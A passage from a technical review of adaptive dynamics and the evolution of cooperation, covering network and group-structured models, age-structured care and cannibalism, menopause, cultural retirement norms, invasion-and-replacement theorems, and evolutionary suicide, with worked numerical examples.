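The two rules give the same relatedness but opposite results when b is more than 4c, so relatedness alone does not determine the direction of evolution. Allen, Nowak and Dieckmann (2013), in *Adaptive dynamics with interaction structure*, combine the effects of who interacts with whom and who replaces whom in one number, the structure coefficient σ. If A(y, x) is the payoff to an individual with trait y from a partner with trait x, the selection gradient is proportional to

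∂A(y, x)/∂y + [(σ − 1)/(σ + 1)] ∂A(x, y)/∂y, at y = x.

The first term is the effect of a mutation on the mutant's own payoff, and the second is its effect on the partner's payoff. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1, so only the first term counts. On a large network where each individual has k neighbours and replacement is death-birth, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), and the fraction in square brackets is 1/k. With four neighbours, an effect on the partner's payoff therefore counts a quarter as much as an effect on the mutant's own.

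For the continuous prisoner's dilemma, the gradient becomes B′(x)/4 − C′(x). With the functions that Ifti and colleagues used, investment settles at about 1.05, whereas it fell to zero in a well-mixed population. The payoff at that investment is about 4.5, compared with a possible maximum of 5.6.

The formula also works for several traits at once. For the reactive strategies (p, q) in repeated games, evolution still follows circles around tit for tat, but cooperation increases over a wider range of strategies. With b = 3, c = 1 and four neighbours, cooperation increases if p − q is above 0.09, compared with 0.33 in a well-mixed population. The population at (0.5, 0.3), which became less cooperative when well mixed, now evolves to full cooperation.

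Allen and colleagues derive their formula from a mutant's chance of taking over a finite population. The formula gives the direction of evolution, but it can't show whether a population branches. They assume that the trait affects only payoffs, so the formula does not cover a trait that also changes how far individuals move.

### Altruism in a habitat with empty sites

Both replacement rules keep every site occupied. In the model of Le Galliard and colleagues, some sites are empty, and individuals can reproduce or move only into an empty neighbouring site. An individual that invests u in helping raises the birth rate of each neighbour by u/n, where n is the number of neighbouring sites, and lowers its own birth rate by κu^γ. The exponent γ determines whether each further unit of help costs more or less than the one before. Selection favours more help if

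(1 − 1/n)r > κγu^(γ−1).

The right side is the cost of a further unit. The factor 1 − 1/n appears because an individual needs an empty neighbouring site to reproduce, so it can receive help from at most n − 1 neighbours. Relatedness r falls as individuals move more:

r = (d/n)/[d + (1 − 1/n)me],

where d is the death rate, m is the rate at which individuals try to move, and e is the fraction of sites next to a resident that are empty.

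For example, a population without help might have four neighbours per site, a birth rate of 2 that falls by 0.1 per unit of mobility, and a death rate of 1. Each unit of help costs 0.1. If nobody moves, relatedness is 0.25 and the left side is 0.19, so helping invades. At a mobility of 4, relatedness is 0.09 and the left side is 0.07, so helping does not invade. The threshold is a mobility of about 2.1.

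Competition for space cancelled the benefit of helping in the island model, but Le Galliard and colleagues calculated that it has almost no effect here. They attribute this to deaths, which keep opening sites that extra offspring can fill. The result depends on help increasing births. If help prevented deaths instead, fewer sites would open and relatives would compete more strongly.

The outcome also depends on how cost increases with investment. If each further unit of help costs more than the one before, the first units have almost no cost, so helping always invades. With κ = 0.005 and γ = 3, investment settles at about 3.5 when nobody moves and at lower values when individuals are more mobile. If cost accelerates more slowly, the outcome can depend on the initial investment. In one set of simulations, populations that started at 5 evolved almost to zero, those that started at 15 evolved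 to a high level, and those that started at 8 or 10 could do either.

If the first units of help reduce the helper's fitness the most, small mutations cannot establish help in a selfish population, but larger ones can. Selection can also drive a population extinct. Some highly mobile populations survive only because their members help each other, and selection reduces this help until too few offspring are born.

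These results come from pair approximation. Simulations of individuals produced the same patterns, although the approximation tended to underestimate how much altruism evolved. On a regular square grid, where neighbours are connected in ways that pair approximation ignores, investment was even higher.

### Branching becomes rarer under weak selection

Le Galliard and colleagues never found branching in their model, where helpers get no direct return on their investment. Helpers do get a direct return in the continuous snowdrift game, and a well-mixed population playing it can branch. Hauert and Doebeli (2021), in *Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, used pair approximation to study this game on a network.

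With death-birth replacement and four neighbours, the selection gradient is proportional to 1.25B′(2x) − C′(x), so investors gain more from investing than in a well-mixed population. To find out whether mutants can invade at the singular strategy, we can extend the earlier count of pairs to the second derivative. For weak selection and the quadratic benefits and costs from the well-mixed game, the conditions are:

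| | Well-mixed | Birth-death, four neighbours | Death-birth, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population approaches the singular strategy if | c₂ > 2b₂ | c₂ > 2b₂ | c₂ > 2.5b₂ |
| Mutants can invade there if | c₂ < b₂ | c₂ < 1.5b₂ | c₂ < 1.875b₂ |
| Outcome of the splitting game | Splits at 0.6 | Stays at 0.6 | Stays at 0.77 |

As in small groups, relatedness strengthens the effect of diminishing returns. The range of c₂ that allows branching shrinks by half under birth-death replacement and by more than a third under death-birth replacement. In the splitting game, everyone gets a payoff of 3.36 under the death-birth rule, compared with 2.69 after the split in a well-mixed population.

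Death-birth replacement also changes the parameter values at which branching occurs. In Hauert's (2021) online example, with b₂ = −0.25 and c₁ = 2, a population on a network branches only if b₁ is less than c₁. The investor then loses more than it gains from the first unit of investment, and a well-mixed population would evolve to zero investment. Mágori (2005) also found that limited dispersal makes branching less likely in a lattice model of competition for resources, and attributed this to the competing types becoming partly separated in space.

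### Strong selection and larger mutations

The diversity that Hauert and Doebeli describe often arises without ordinary branching. Hauert reports simulations on a 100 × 100 grid with death-birth replacement and different strengths of selection. In the prisoner's dilemma with constant costs and benefits, pair approximation predicts full investment if the cost is less than a quarter of the benefit, and no investment otherwise. The simulations closely matched this prediction under moderate selection. But when selection was ten times stronger and the cost was 0.3 of the benefit, high and low investors coexisted.

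The pairwise invasibility plot shows why. Mutants that invest slightly more than the residents cannot invade, but those that invest much more can. As selection becomes stronger, the range of investments at which mutants cannot invade narrows, until a rare large mutation or a series of small ones can cross it. As with reciprocal strategies, the selection gradient does not account for the mutants that invest much more.

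Strong selection also changed the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma with the singular strategy at 1.05. No mutant could invade a population at that investment when selection was weak, but when it was strong, mutants that invested more could invade, though not those that invested less, and the population split in simulations. In the snowdrift game, strong selection made lasting diversity much more common than expected from the gradient and second derivatives.

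Hauert then reduced the size of mutations in four snowdrift examples that had produced diversity under strong selection. In three, shrinking the typical step from 0.01 to 0.0001 restored the outcome that adaptive dynamics predicted. In the fourth, the population still split with steps of 0.000001, though much more slowly. Local interaction therefore makes gradual branching less common, but it can help different types coexist when selection is strong and mutations are not tiny.

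### Public goods shared between neighbours

So far each benefit has gone to one partner, or to the two members of a pair. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* extends the analysis to a network where each individual and its k neighbours share a common pot. With four neighbours, everyone takes part in five such games, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. Under death-birth replacement, investment increases if

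1.4B′(5x) > C′(x),

where B is the benefit to each member and B′(5x) is the slope of B at the group's total investment. In a well-mixed population, the factor 1.4 would be 1.

If each unit invested costs c and produces a total benefit of b, shared equally among the five members, investment rises to its maximum when b is more than 3.57c. In a well-mixed population, b would have to exceed 5c. The article notes that 3.57 is also lower than the threshold of 4 for the prisoner's dilemma on the same network. This comparison makes public goods games look more favourable to altruism than they are, because contributors get back a fifth of the benefit they produce, or 0.2b. The network adds only 0.08b to that return, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it adds 0.25b to a return of zero.

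If the benefit levels off as the pot grows, investment can settle at an intermediate value, which is always evolutionarily stable in this model. In one example, this value is 0.53, compared with 0.46 in a well-mixed population.

The third type of benefit is sigmoid, meaning it stays low until the group's total investment approaches a threshold T, then rises steeply and levels off. Suppose the maximum benefit to each member is 2, each unit of investment costs 1 and the steepness of the curve is 5. With T = 0.3, investment evolves to 0.16 from any starting point. With T = 2.5, it evolves to 0.60 if it starts above 0.40 and to zero otherwise. With T = 4.8, it evolves to full investment if it starts above 0.86 and to zero otherwise. The network has little influence here. In a well-mixed population with T = 2.5, investment would evolve to 0.58 if it started above 0.42 and to zero otherwise. Simulations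 on a square grid supported the predictions for all three types of benefit.

### Groups that compete along a ring

Neighbours can also be whole groups. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026), groups of about 100 individuals are arranged in a ring. Members of a group play a well-mixed continuous prisoner's dilemma with each other, and each group plays the same game against the groups on either side, using its members' average investment. Cooperation is at a disadvantage in both games. Payoffs from the games between groups influence which groups split in two and which go extinct. When a group splits, one half replaces the extinct neighbour.

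Ispolatov and colleagues find that cooperation can persist if selection within groups is not too strong relative to selection between them. Selection has to act locally, in the choice between a group's two neighbours. Choosing the best or worst group on the whole ring is not essential.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that a row of groups that invest 1 meets a row that invests 0, with b = 3 and c = 1. Cooperating groups have a payoff of 2, except for the one at the boundary, which has 0.5. The defecting group at the boundary has 1.5, and those behind it have 0. When a random group goes extinct, its more successful neighbour replaces it. If the defecting group at the boundary disappears, its cooperating neighbour has 0.5 and its defecting neighbour has 0, so a cooperating group replaces it. If the cooperating group at the boundary disappears, its cooperating neighbour has 2 and its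 defecting neighbour has 1.5, so a cooperating group replaces it too. The boundary can therefore move only in the cooperators' favour.

If groups with higher payoffs anywhere on the ring are more likely to split, and each group that splits replaces a random neighbour, defectors advance. The most successful cooperating groups mostly replace other cooperators, while at the boundary the defecting group splits more often than the cooperating one. If a splitting group replaces its less successful neighbour instead, cooperators advance again, because boundary cooperators replace the defectors next to them while boundary defectors replace other defectors. Local selection can therefore protect cooperation whether birth or death comes first.

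The example leaves out evolution within groups, which steadily reduces investment. In the full model, a splitting group divides its members at random, so one half may be more cooperative than the other, and selection between groups requires such differences. Ispolatov and colleagues started their simulations with an average investment of about half the maximum, so they tested whether cooperation can persist, not whether it can invade a population without it.

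## What happens when age structure and local interaction act together?

Age differences alone did not let rare helpers invade, but interaction between neighbours sometimes did. Lion and van Baalen (2009), in *The evolution of juvenile-adult interactions in populations structured in age and space*, combined the two in a model of adults that either protect the juveniles next to them or eat them. Only cannibalism evolves in a well-mixed population, but care can also evolve on a network because the juveniles near an adult are often its own offspring.

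### Protecting or eating the young next door

Each site on the network has six neighbouring sites and holds one juvenile, one adult or nobody. Adults send their offspring to random neighbouring sites, and an offspring survives only if its site is empty. Juveniles mature at a rate of 2, and adults die at a rate of 1. The evolving trait is an adult's investment x in the juveniles around it, which is positive for care and negative for cannibalism. A juvenile's death rate is

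1.5 − 1.5x × (fraction of neighbouring sites that hold adults),

and an adult's birth rate is

4 − k(eˣ − 1) × (fraction of neighbouring sites that hold juveniles).

The parameter k sets how much adults lose by providing care and how much they gain from cannibalism, since eating juveniles gives them more energy for reproduction. Adults cannot tell their own offspring from others'.

In a well-mixed population, care fails for the same reason as in the common nursery. A rare mutant's investment affects only its own birth rate, which falls as investment rises. Investment therefore falls to zero and then becomes negative, as adults turn to cannibalism.

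Simulations on a network gave a different result. Lion and van Baalen set k = 0.1 and introduced a few mutants with an investment of 0.5 into a population of residents that invested nothing. The mutants displaced the residents on both a random network and a triangular grid, though much more slowly on the grid.

### The growth rate of a cluster

While the mutants are still rare in the whole population, the mix of neighbours around them settles, as in the model of Le Galliard and colleagues. Here the proportions of juveniles and adults in the mutant cluster settle too. Lion and van Baalen prove that mutant juveniles and adults then increase at the same rate, which is the invasion fitness.

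The proof relies on counting pairs of neighbouring mutant juveniles and adults in two ways, per adult and per juvenile. Once the average number of mutant juveniles beside each mutant adult is constant, the number of mutant adults must grow at the same rate as the number of juvenile–adult pairs. The average number of mutant adults beside each mutant juvenile is also constant, so the number of mutant juveniles must grow at that rate too. As with age classes in a well-mixed population, this rate is the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix, but the matrix now describes pairs of neighbours instead of individuals.

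The cluster also has its own age distribution. If it grows at rate λ, it has (1 + λ)/2 juveniles per adult. A cluster growing at rate 0.1 has 0.55 juveniles per adult, while the residents have 0.5. The difference shrinks as the mutant becomes more similar to the resident.

In the ordinary pair approximation of a population without care or cannibalism, mutants cluster enough to make up about a third of the adults around a mutant juvenile. The only mutant among these adults is the juvenile's parent. The parent occupies one of the six sites around the juvenile and is alive for 78% of the juvenile stage on average, so mutant adults hold 78%/6, or 13%, of these sites. Adults as a whole occupy 37.5% of the sites around a juvenile.

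### Three terms in the selection gradient

For a mutant with investment y close to the residents' investment x, the selection gradient has the sign of

1.5a + 2 ∂(Be)/∂y + 1.5x ∂A/∂y.

Here a is the fraction of sites around a mutant juvenile that hold mutant adults, and A is the fraction that hold adults of either type. B is the mutants' birth rate, and e is the fraction of sites beside a mutant adult that are empty.

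The term 1.5a is the protection that mutant juveniles get from mutant adults, which is zero in a well-mixed population. The term containing Be measures how many of the mutants' offspring settle. Care reduces this number by lowering the birth rate, and also changes how much empty space the mutants have around them. The term containing A matters only if the residents already invest. A mutation that changes the number of adults around mutant juveniles changes how much care or cannibalism those juveniles experience.

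When the residents do not invest, the last term is zero and pair approximation gives these values:

| Effect of slightly more care | k = 0.4 | k = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of mutant juveniles | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Lower birth rate | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| Less empty space beside mutant adults | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| **Total** | **+0.03** | **−0.08** |

Care therefore invades when k is 0.4, and cannibalism invades when k is 1.3. With the lower cost, the loss of empty space matters more than the loss of births. A juvenile saved by care occupies a site where a mutant adult could have placed another offspring. Le Galliard and colleagues had expected this kind of competition between relatives when help prevents deaths rather than increasing births.

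Lion and van Baalen found one singular strategy at each cost, both convergence stable and evolutionarily stable, so investment evolves to it and stays there. In simulations with costs of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3, the final investment fell as the cost rose. Adults evolve to protect juveniles at the two lowest costs and to eat them at 1.3, with the switch close to 0.9.

These outcomes depend on how steeply births fall as an adult invests more in care. In the model, each further unit of care reduces the adult's births by more than the one before. In preliminary results where the reduction levelled off instead, the singular strategy was a repeller, so a population could evolve towards either care or cannibalism depending on where it started. Lion and van Baalen also expect different results if care shortens the adult's life instead of reducing its births.

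### An error in the pair approximation

The ordinary pair approximation correctly predicts the direction of these effects but consistently underestimates the stable investment. It places the switch from care to cannibalism at a k of about 0.63, well below 0.9. These errors were unexpected because the simulations used random networks, on which the approximation should work well.

The error comes from the empty sites beside mutant adults. The approximation assumes that the other neighbours of such a site are a random sample of the neighbours of all empty sites, which implies that almost none of them are mutants while mutants are rare. But an empty site at the edge of a cluster often borders several of its members. Lion and van Baalen illustrate this with four occupied sites on a large, otherwise empty grid. An empty site chosen at random almost never has an occupied neighbour, but if one neighbour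 is known to be occupied, each of the others is occupied with probability 1/10. An offspring born at the edge of a mutant cluster may therefore get care from mutant adults other than its parent.

To correct the approximation, Lion and van Baalen assumed that 13% of the other adults around such a site are mutants. With no investment in the population, this raises the fraction of sites around a mutant juvenile that hold mutant adults from 13.0% to 15.4%. When k is 0.4, this 2.4-point increase doubles the selection gradient, because the gradient is a small difference between larger gains and losses. The correction also moves the switch from 0.63 to about 0.90. Errors of this kind matter most near a singular strategy, where the gains and losses almost cancel.

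Lion and van Baalen chose the figure of 13% because it made the predicted investments match the simulations, so it is not an independent prediction. It also slightly overstates the clustering they measured. Still, this single value gave accurate predictions over the whole range of costs, which supports their explanation of where the error arises.

Their evidence that age classes cause the error is less direct. In their resident population, the frequencies of groups of three neighbouring sites differed from what the approximation assumes, unlike in similar models of altruism without age classes. But correcting these frequencies in the resident population hardly improved the prediction of investment, and most of the error came from the mutant cluster. The approximation also tended to underestimate altruism in the model of Le Galliard and colleagues, which has no age classes. Age structure probably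 makes the error worse, but may not be its only source.

The approximation predicted the frequencies of neighbouring pairs in the resident population very well, so checking it against the residents' ecology would not have revealed that its evolutionary predictions were wrong.

### Why overlapping generations help

In the island model from the section on relatives, all adults died after reproducing, and competition between relatives exactly cancelled the benefit of helping. Taylor and Irwin (2000), in *Overlapping generations can promote altruistic behavior*, instead let each adult survive to the next generation with probability s. Survivors keep their places, and juveniles compete for the places left by the dead.

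Suppose again that helping lowers the helper's fecundity by c and raises its groupmates' combined fecundity by b. The selection gradient then has the sign of

−c + rb − q(b − c).

Here r is again the relatedness of groupmates, and q is the probability that an extra juvenile stays at home and displaces another juvenile that also stayed and carries the same mutation. When no adults survive, q equals r and the benefit cancels, as before.

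Survival breaks this equality. Two adults that both survive are exactly as related as they were a generation earlier, because neither has been replaced by an immigrant. If only one survives, only the newcomer could have come from elsewhere. Relatedness therefore rises above q. These are the values for groups of two in which 20% of juveniles disperse, as in the earlier example:

| Adult survival s | Relatedness r | Competition q | Helping invades if |
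|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | b > 5.75c |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.53 | b > 3.75c |

The conditions are still hard to meet. The earlier example with b = 3 and c = 1 fails to meet them at every level of survival. The same pattern holds when groups lie along a line or on a grid and juveniles move only to adjacent groups.

The result also requires that help increases fecundity. Suppose half of all adults survive, and help instead keeps a groupmate alive. The groupmate carries the helper's mutation with probability 0.60. If it had died, a juvenile would have taken its place and carried the mutation with probability 0.64, because the juvenile might have been the helper's own offspring. Saving the groupmate therefore slightly reduces the number of mutants, even if helping does the helper no harm. This disadvantage shrinks as adult survival rises, but never becomes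 an advantage.

Taylor and Irwin obtained similar results for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which individuals play either tit for tat or unconditional defection. With their payoffs and a 60% chance of another round, selection in an unstructured population favours more tit for tat only if individuals already choose it with a probability above 0.5. In groups of five where half of the breeders survive and 80% of breeders were born locally, this threshold drops to 0.32 if payoffs affect fecundity. Groups alone or overlapping generations alone would leave it at 0.5. If payoffs affect survival, the threshold rises above 0.5.

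Dispersal can also evolve, and it is a form of help because it frees places for relatives. If half of all dispersers die on the way, the share of juveniles that disperse from groups of two evolves to 42% when no adults survive and 47% when half survive. More dispersal lowers relatedness, but Taylor and Irwin proved that higher adult survival still makes it easier for helping to evolve.

### Helping early or late in life

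In Taylor and Irwin's model, relatedness is the same for adults of every age. In a real group, it can change over an individual's life as relatives die or leave and others replace them. Johnstone and Cant (2010), in *The evolution of menopause in cetaceans and humans*, calculated this change for groups with separate sexes and asked at which ages selection favours a female that gives up some offspring so that others in her group have more.

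The answer depends mainly on how closely a breeding female is related to the males in her group. Suppose a group has three breeding females and three breeding males, each with a 0.1 probability of dying per breeding season. Both sexes stay in the group where they were born, but females mate only with males from other groups, as resident killer whales do. A new female breeder's relatedness to the local males is only about 0.09, because her father lives elsewhere. As these males die, her own sons and those of her female relatives replace them. Her relatedness to the males rises to about 0.19 after ten seasons and eventually approaches 0.25, while her relatedness to the other females stays close to 0.24.

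Johnstone and Cant compared this arrangement with two others:

| Who leaves the group | Where females mate | A female's relatedness to her group | Selection for helping is strongest | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly males | Within the group | Falls with age | Early in life | Most social mammals |
| Mostly females | Within the group | Rises with age | Late in life | Great apes, ancestral humans |
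| Neither sex | Outside the group | Rises with age | Late in life | Resident killer whales, pilot whales |

If mating is local and both sexes disperse equally, as most earlier models assumed, relatedness does not change with age and this effect disappears.

In the two arrangements where relatedness rises, selection may favour harming others early in life. Reproduction can be a form of harm, since a female's offspring use food and breeding places that others need, so a female that stops breeding helps her group. Johnstone and Cant propose that this favoured menopause in humans and some whales, while in most cooperative mammals the young delay breeding and help.

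Some independent evidence supports the whale case. A son's offspring grow up in other groups and do not compete with his mother's family, so the model predicts that mothers should favour sons. Johnstone and Cant cite observations that killer whale mothers associate more closely with adult sons than with adult daughters. Whaling records also suggest that male pilot whales suckle into their teens, while females stop at about four to six years.

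The human case is weaker, because it depends on whether women usually left their birth group in the distant past. Genetic data and comparisons with other apes suggest that they did, but Johnstone and Cant call the evidence "far from conclusive", and residence among present-day foragers is often flexible. Rising relatedness is also not enough by itself to produce menopause. Johnstone and Cant do not expect it in every species where males stay in their birth group, because the disadvantages of breeding and the benefits of help also differ between species.

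The later paper *Avoidance of reproductive conflict and the evolution of menopause in chimpanzees* applies the same formulae to wild chimpanzees, using the relatedness observed at Ngogo, in Uganda. If the group is taken to be the whole community, selection favours helping throughout a female's life, and increasingly so as she ages. With smaller subgroups, selection favours harming at first and helping from about the age of 40. Whether selection favours helping or harming early in life therefore depends on which animals compete with each other, and relatedness data alone cannot show this.

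Ellis, Franks and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of menopause in toothed whales*, studied five whale species with menopause. According to the University of Exeter's *Menopause explains why some female whales live so long*, their females live about 40 years longer than other female whales of similar size, but do not breed for longer. These whales therefore seem to have evolved menopause by living longer after breeding, rather than by stopping breeding earlier. Johnstone and Cant's model explains why help given late in life would be valuable, but it holds the death rate constant, so it does not show how a longer life evolves.

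Behaviour can also change with age for reasons other than adaptation to changing relatedness. *Social ageing*, a review of late-life behaviour in mammals, points out that ageing animals lose the companions they grew up with, and that this loss alone may make them less sociable.

### Retiring to teach, as cultural evolution

Older people also help by teaching, and they often teach children who are not their relatives. In *When to retire*, Goto and Plotkin (2026) modelled this as cultural evolution, in which groups compete through their social norms instead of their genes. The evolving trait is the rate at which people retire from both hunting and reproduction to become teachers. This rate represents a norm about when to stop, and the model does not address the biological causes of menopause.

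Teachers turn amateur hunters into experts, who bring back more food. Everyone in the group shares the food, including the teachers, and the birth rate rises with the amount per person. More retirement makes the remaining hunters more skilled but leaves fewer of them, and it shortens each person's reproductive life. When two groups with different norms compete for the same limited environment, the winner is the one with the larger value of

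F/(r + d),

where F is the food obtained per person, r is now the retirement rate and d is the death rate of hunters. This is the food return per person multiplied by the average length of a hunting life.

The number of teachers matters, not just their share of the group, because the model assumes that each additional teacher speeds up everyone's learning. In one example, experts get three times as much food as amateurs, and hunters die at a rate of 0.025 and teachers at 0.5. Teaching would increase food per person in any group of more than about three people, but it can evolve only in groups of more than about 57, because the gain must also make up for the shorter reproductive life.

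When a group with a retirement rate of 0.01 competes with a larger population in which nobody retires, the outcome depends on the group's size. The larger population scores 41.6. A group of 40 scores 36.4 and dies out, while a group of 300 scores 58.5 and takes over. A single person who adopts the group's norm has nobody of the same type to teach, so the usual test with one rare mutant would always reject the norm.

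Small changes to an existing norm fail for the same reason. If 700 residents also retire at a rate of 0.01, they score 69.2, because they have more teachers than a group of 300 with the same norm. A group of 300 with a slightly higher or lower rate therefore loses, so a range of retirement rates can resist invasion. With 700 residents and 300 newcomers, the rates in this range make between about 0.3% and 3.6% of the population teachers. Food return per person would be highest with 5.3%, so competition between norms leaves too few teachers to maximize it. The range shrinks to a single value, reachable by small changes to the norm, only when the two groups start at equal size.

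Goto and Plotkin conclude that the process suits cultural evolution, where many people can adopt a substantially different norm at once, but not genetic evolution, where a mutation begins in one individual. They also stress, correctly, that teaching evolves here without kinship, but the model still includes assortment. Teachers instruct only people who share their norm, and hunters give food only to people who share theirs, so all the benefits of teaching go to the type that does the teaching. In the genetic models, relatedness also directs benefits to the type that provides them, but less completely. When Goto and Plotkin let the two groups share part of their food with each other, both norms could coexist.

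## Does a mutant that can invade also replace the resident?

Positive invasion fitness means that mutants increase while they are rare. The increase may stop once they are common, because by then they have changed the environment in which we tested them. In the snowdrift game, for example, rare defectors spread among cooperators but level off at 20% of the population. Adaptive dynamics treats evolution as a series of replacements, so we need a reason to expect that invading mutants usually replace the resident.

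### Why a similar mutant takes over

Write h for the difference between the mutant's trait y and the resident's trait x, and p for the mutants' share of the population. This share changes at the rate p(1 − p) times the difference between the two types' growth rates. For small h, that difference is approximately

hD(x) + ½h²[M − (M + R)p],

where D is the selection gradient, and M and R are the second derivatives of invasion fitness in the mutant's and the resident's trait. Only the second term contains p. If h is small and D is not close to zero, the first term is much larger, so the difference keeps the same sign from the first mutant to the last resident.

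The splitting game from the section on well-mixed populations has M = 0.4 and R = 5.2. If residents invest 0.3, mutants that invest 0.31 have an advantage of 0.0072 when they are rare and 0.0069 when they have almost taken over. If payoffs add directly to growth rates, the mutants' share takes about 1,300 units of time to rise from 1% to 99%. Halving h would double this time, but it would not change how quickly the population returns to its usual size after a disturbance. With small mutations, the population's size therefore settles long before the mutants' share changes much.

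Geritz (2005) proved in *Resident-invader dynamics and the coexistence of similar strategies* that such mutants replace the residents. His proof builds on the "Tube Theorem" from *Invasion dynamics and attractor inheritance* (Geritz, Gyllenberg and colleagues, 2002). According to this theorem, if mutants are similar enough to the residents, the combined number of both types stays close to the previous number of residents. Identical mutants would not change the total at all, and nearly identical ones change it only slightly.

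Within these limits, the mutants replace the residents completely, because the two types can neither settle into a constant mixture nor cycle indefinitely. In a constant mixture both growth rates would be zero, and so would their difference, but for similar types that difference is close to hD(x), which is not zero. Geritz ruled out cycles by showing that any small region of possible population states shrinks over time, whereas the region enclosed by a cycle would have to keep its area.

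The proof requires a resident population that returns to a steady size after small disturbances, and growth rates that vary smoothly with the trait and the environment. All individuals must belong to one class, and their effects on the environment must add up, as when each individual uses a certain amount of food. Geritz credits the version for a single trait to Dercole's 2002 doctoral thesis, which also allows for several resident types.

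When a mutation changes several traits, its effects on fitness may cancel. A mutant might invest more and move less, and gain as much fitness from one change as it loses from the other. The resident then behaves like a singular strategy for that mutation, even if each trait on its own is under selection, and the mutant may coexist with the resident.

Geritz's second theorem also covers residents at or near a singular strategy. For a single trait it requires only that M + R is not zero. Two invasion tests, one in each direction, then determine the outcome for similar types:

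| Mutant invades residents | Resident invades mutants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Mutants take over |
| No | Yes | Residents remain |
| Yes | Yes | Both persist in one stable mixture |
| No | No | The type that starts above a threshold share wins |

At most one mixture of the two types stays constant. This is not obvious, because every mixture would stay constant if the types were identical, and a slight difference between them might have preserved several of these mixtures.

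### Classes and changing environments

When a population has age classes or life stages, the mutants' share can also change without selection until the mutants are spread across the classes in the usual proportions. In *Invasion implies substitution in ecological communities with class-structured populations*, Priklopil and Lehmann separate this fast adjustment from the slow change that selection causes. They prove that a mutant that can invade replaces the resident if the two are similar, in well-mixed communities of several species with any finite number of classes. The selection gradient stays constant during the replacement, and we can calculate it from the resident population's class sizes, growth rates and reproductive values alone. The proof is for one evolving trait and populations at a steady state. Because it assumes a well-mixed community, it does not by itself show that invading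 mutants replace residents in groups of relatives or on networks.

In a fluctuating population, the total does not stay close to a steady size. *Resident-invader dynamics of similar strategies in fluctuating environments* shows that the mutants' share still changes slowly, even when the total varies widely and unpredictably, and that the two invasion tests still determine the outcome. This result requires the residents to have a long-run growth rate of zero and a very small chance of being close to extinction at any given time. Outside influences such as the weather may be random, but their long-run pattern must be stable.

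This later work also drops the requirement that individuals' effects on the environment add up. In one of its examples, prey hide from predators, whose numbers depend on how many prey they catch. How much each prey animal competes with the others then depends on the number of predators, so the total competition isn't a sum of fixed contributions. The results also extend to some populations with classes. Cantrell, Cosner and Lam generalized Geritz's results to infinite-dimensional systems, which can describe populations spread continuously over space.

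### When the two types coexist

Close to a singular strategy, D is so small that the term containing p can determine the outcome. In the splitting game, the singular strategy is to invest 0.6. If residents invest 0.595 and mutants 0.605, the mutants have an advantage of 0.00014 when rare and an equal disadvantage when nearly everyone is a mutant. The two types therefore settle at equal numbers, which is how branching can begin. Mutants that invest 0.01 more than the residents coexist with them only if the residents invest between about 0.589 and 0.601.

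Large trait differences can have the same effect far from a singular strategy, because h² is then no longer small. When residents invest 0.3, a mutant that invests 1 has a large advantage of 0.60 while it is rare, but it stops spreading once it makes up 44% of the population. The theorem guarantees that sufficiently small mutations lead to replacement, but it gives no limit on their size. In this game, any mutant that invests between 0.3 and about 0.57 replaces residents that invest 0.3.

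In other models with large differences between mutant and resident, even testing invasion in both directions can give the wrong answer. Mutants may invade and then coexist with residents that could not invade a population of mutants. The residents persist only because they were common to begin with, and would not recover if an accident made them rare. Geritz's second theorem rules this out for similar types.

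### Populations with more than one stable size

The same residents can sometimes settle at either of two sizes, and a mutant may be able to invade at only one of them. Geritz discusses a model by Dercole, Ferrière and Rinaldi in which each individual's growth rate in a population of size N is

A − bN/(1 + N²) − cN.

The middle term is a loss that first rises and then falls as the population grows. With A = 2, b = 4 and c = 0.2, the population can settle at a size of about 0.68 or 7.3, in arbitrary units. The smaller equilibrium disappears if A rises above about 2.21, and the larger one if A falls below about 1.74.

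In the full model, A depends on the evolving trait. At either stable size, the trait evolves towards a value where that size disappears. Just before the trait reaches that value, a mutant invades and pushes the population to the other size, where the mutant does worse than the residents and dies out. Theorists call this "the resident strikes back". At the new size, selection acts in the opposite direction, so the trait evolves back until the population switches again, and the cycle repeats.

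The Tube Theorem shows that small mutations cannot cause such a switch unless the current stable size is about to disappear. Otherwise, the new residents stay at the stable size their predecessors had, which Geritz and colleagues call attractor inheritance. The closer a population is to losing its stable size, the smaller mutations must be for this to hold.

### Evolving to extinction

Sometimes the only other size at which the population can settle is zero. A mutant that is about to take over can then drive the whole population extinct, itself included. Theorists call this evolutionary suicide.

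A public good can create this danger. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* models cooperating yeast in which all cells grow more slowly once producers fall below a critical number. In the model, a cooperative population with cheaters is extremely unlikely to adapt in time to survive a harsher environment.

We can turn this into a model of suicide by letting investment x vary and making the good essential. Suppose each individual dies at a rate of 0.1 and gives birth at a rate of

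0.5[1 + 0.1(1 − x)](1 − N/1000),

so investing less means slightly more births. If total investment xN falls below 100, all birth rates drop by 90%, and deaths exceed births at any population size. A population therefore needs at least 100/x individuals to sustain itself.

| Investment x | Size at which the population settles | Minimum size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 810 | 200 |
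| 0.2 | 815 | 500 |
| 0.13 | 816 | 769 |
| 0.12 | None | 833 |

Everyone shares the good equally, so a mutant that invests slightly less than the residents can always invade. Investment falls step by step from 1 to 0.13, and each mutant replaces its predecessor, as the theorem predicts. A mutant that invests 0.12 also invades, but when its share reaches about 75%, total investment drops below 100 and everyone dies. Population size rises slightly until the collapse, so it can't be used as a warning sign here.

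The population goes extinct only because it cannot live without the good. If birth rates dropped by 50% instead of 90%, about 630 individuals would survive the loss. Producers could then recover if they had better access to the small amount of the good they made, as in the yeast model.

Before the collapse, the model also illustrates the pessimization principle from *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Diekmann, 2004). If the environment affects individuals through only one quantity, selection always makes that quantity worse. A successful mutant can grow in conditions where residents only just replace themselves, so it keeps growing until conditions are too poor for the residents. In the example, the unused fraction of the habitat, 1 − N/1000, falls from 20% to 18.4%. Such deterioration leads to extinction only if there is a point beyond which the population can no longer sustain itself.

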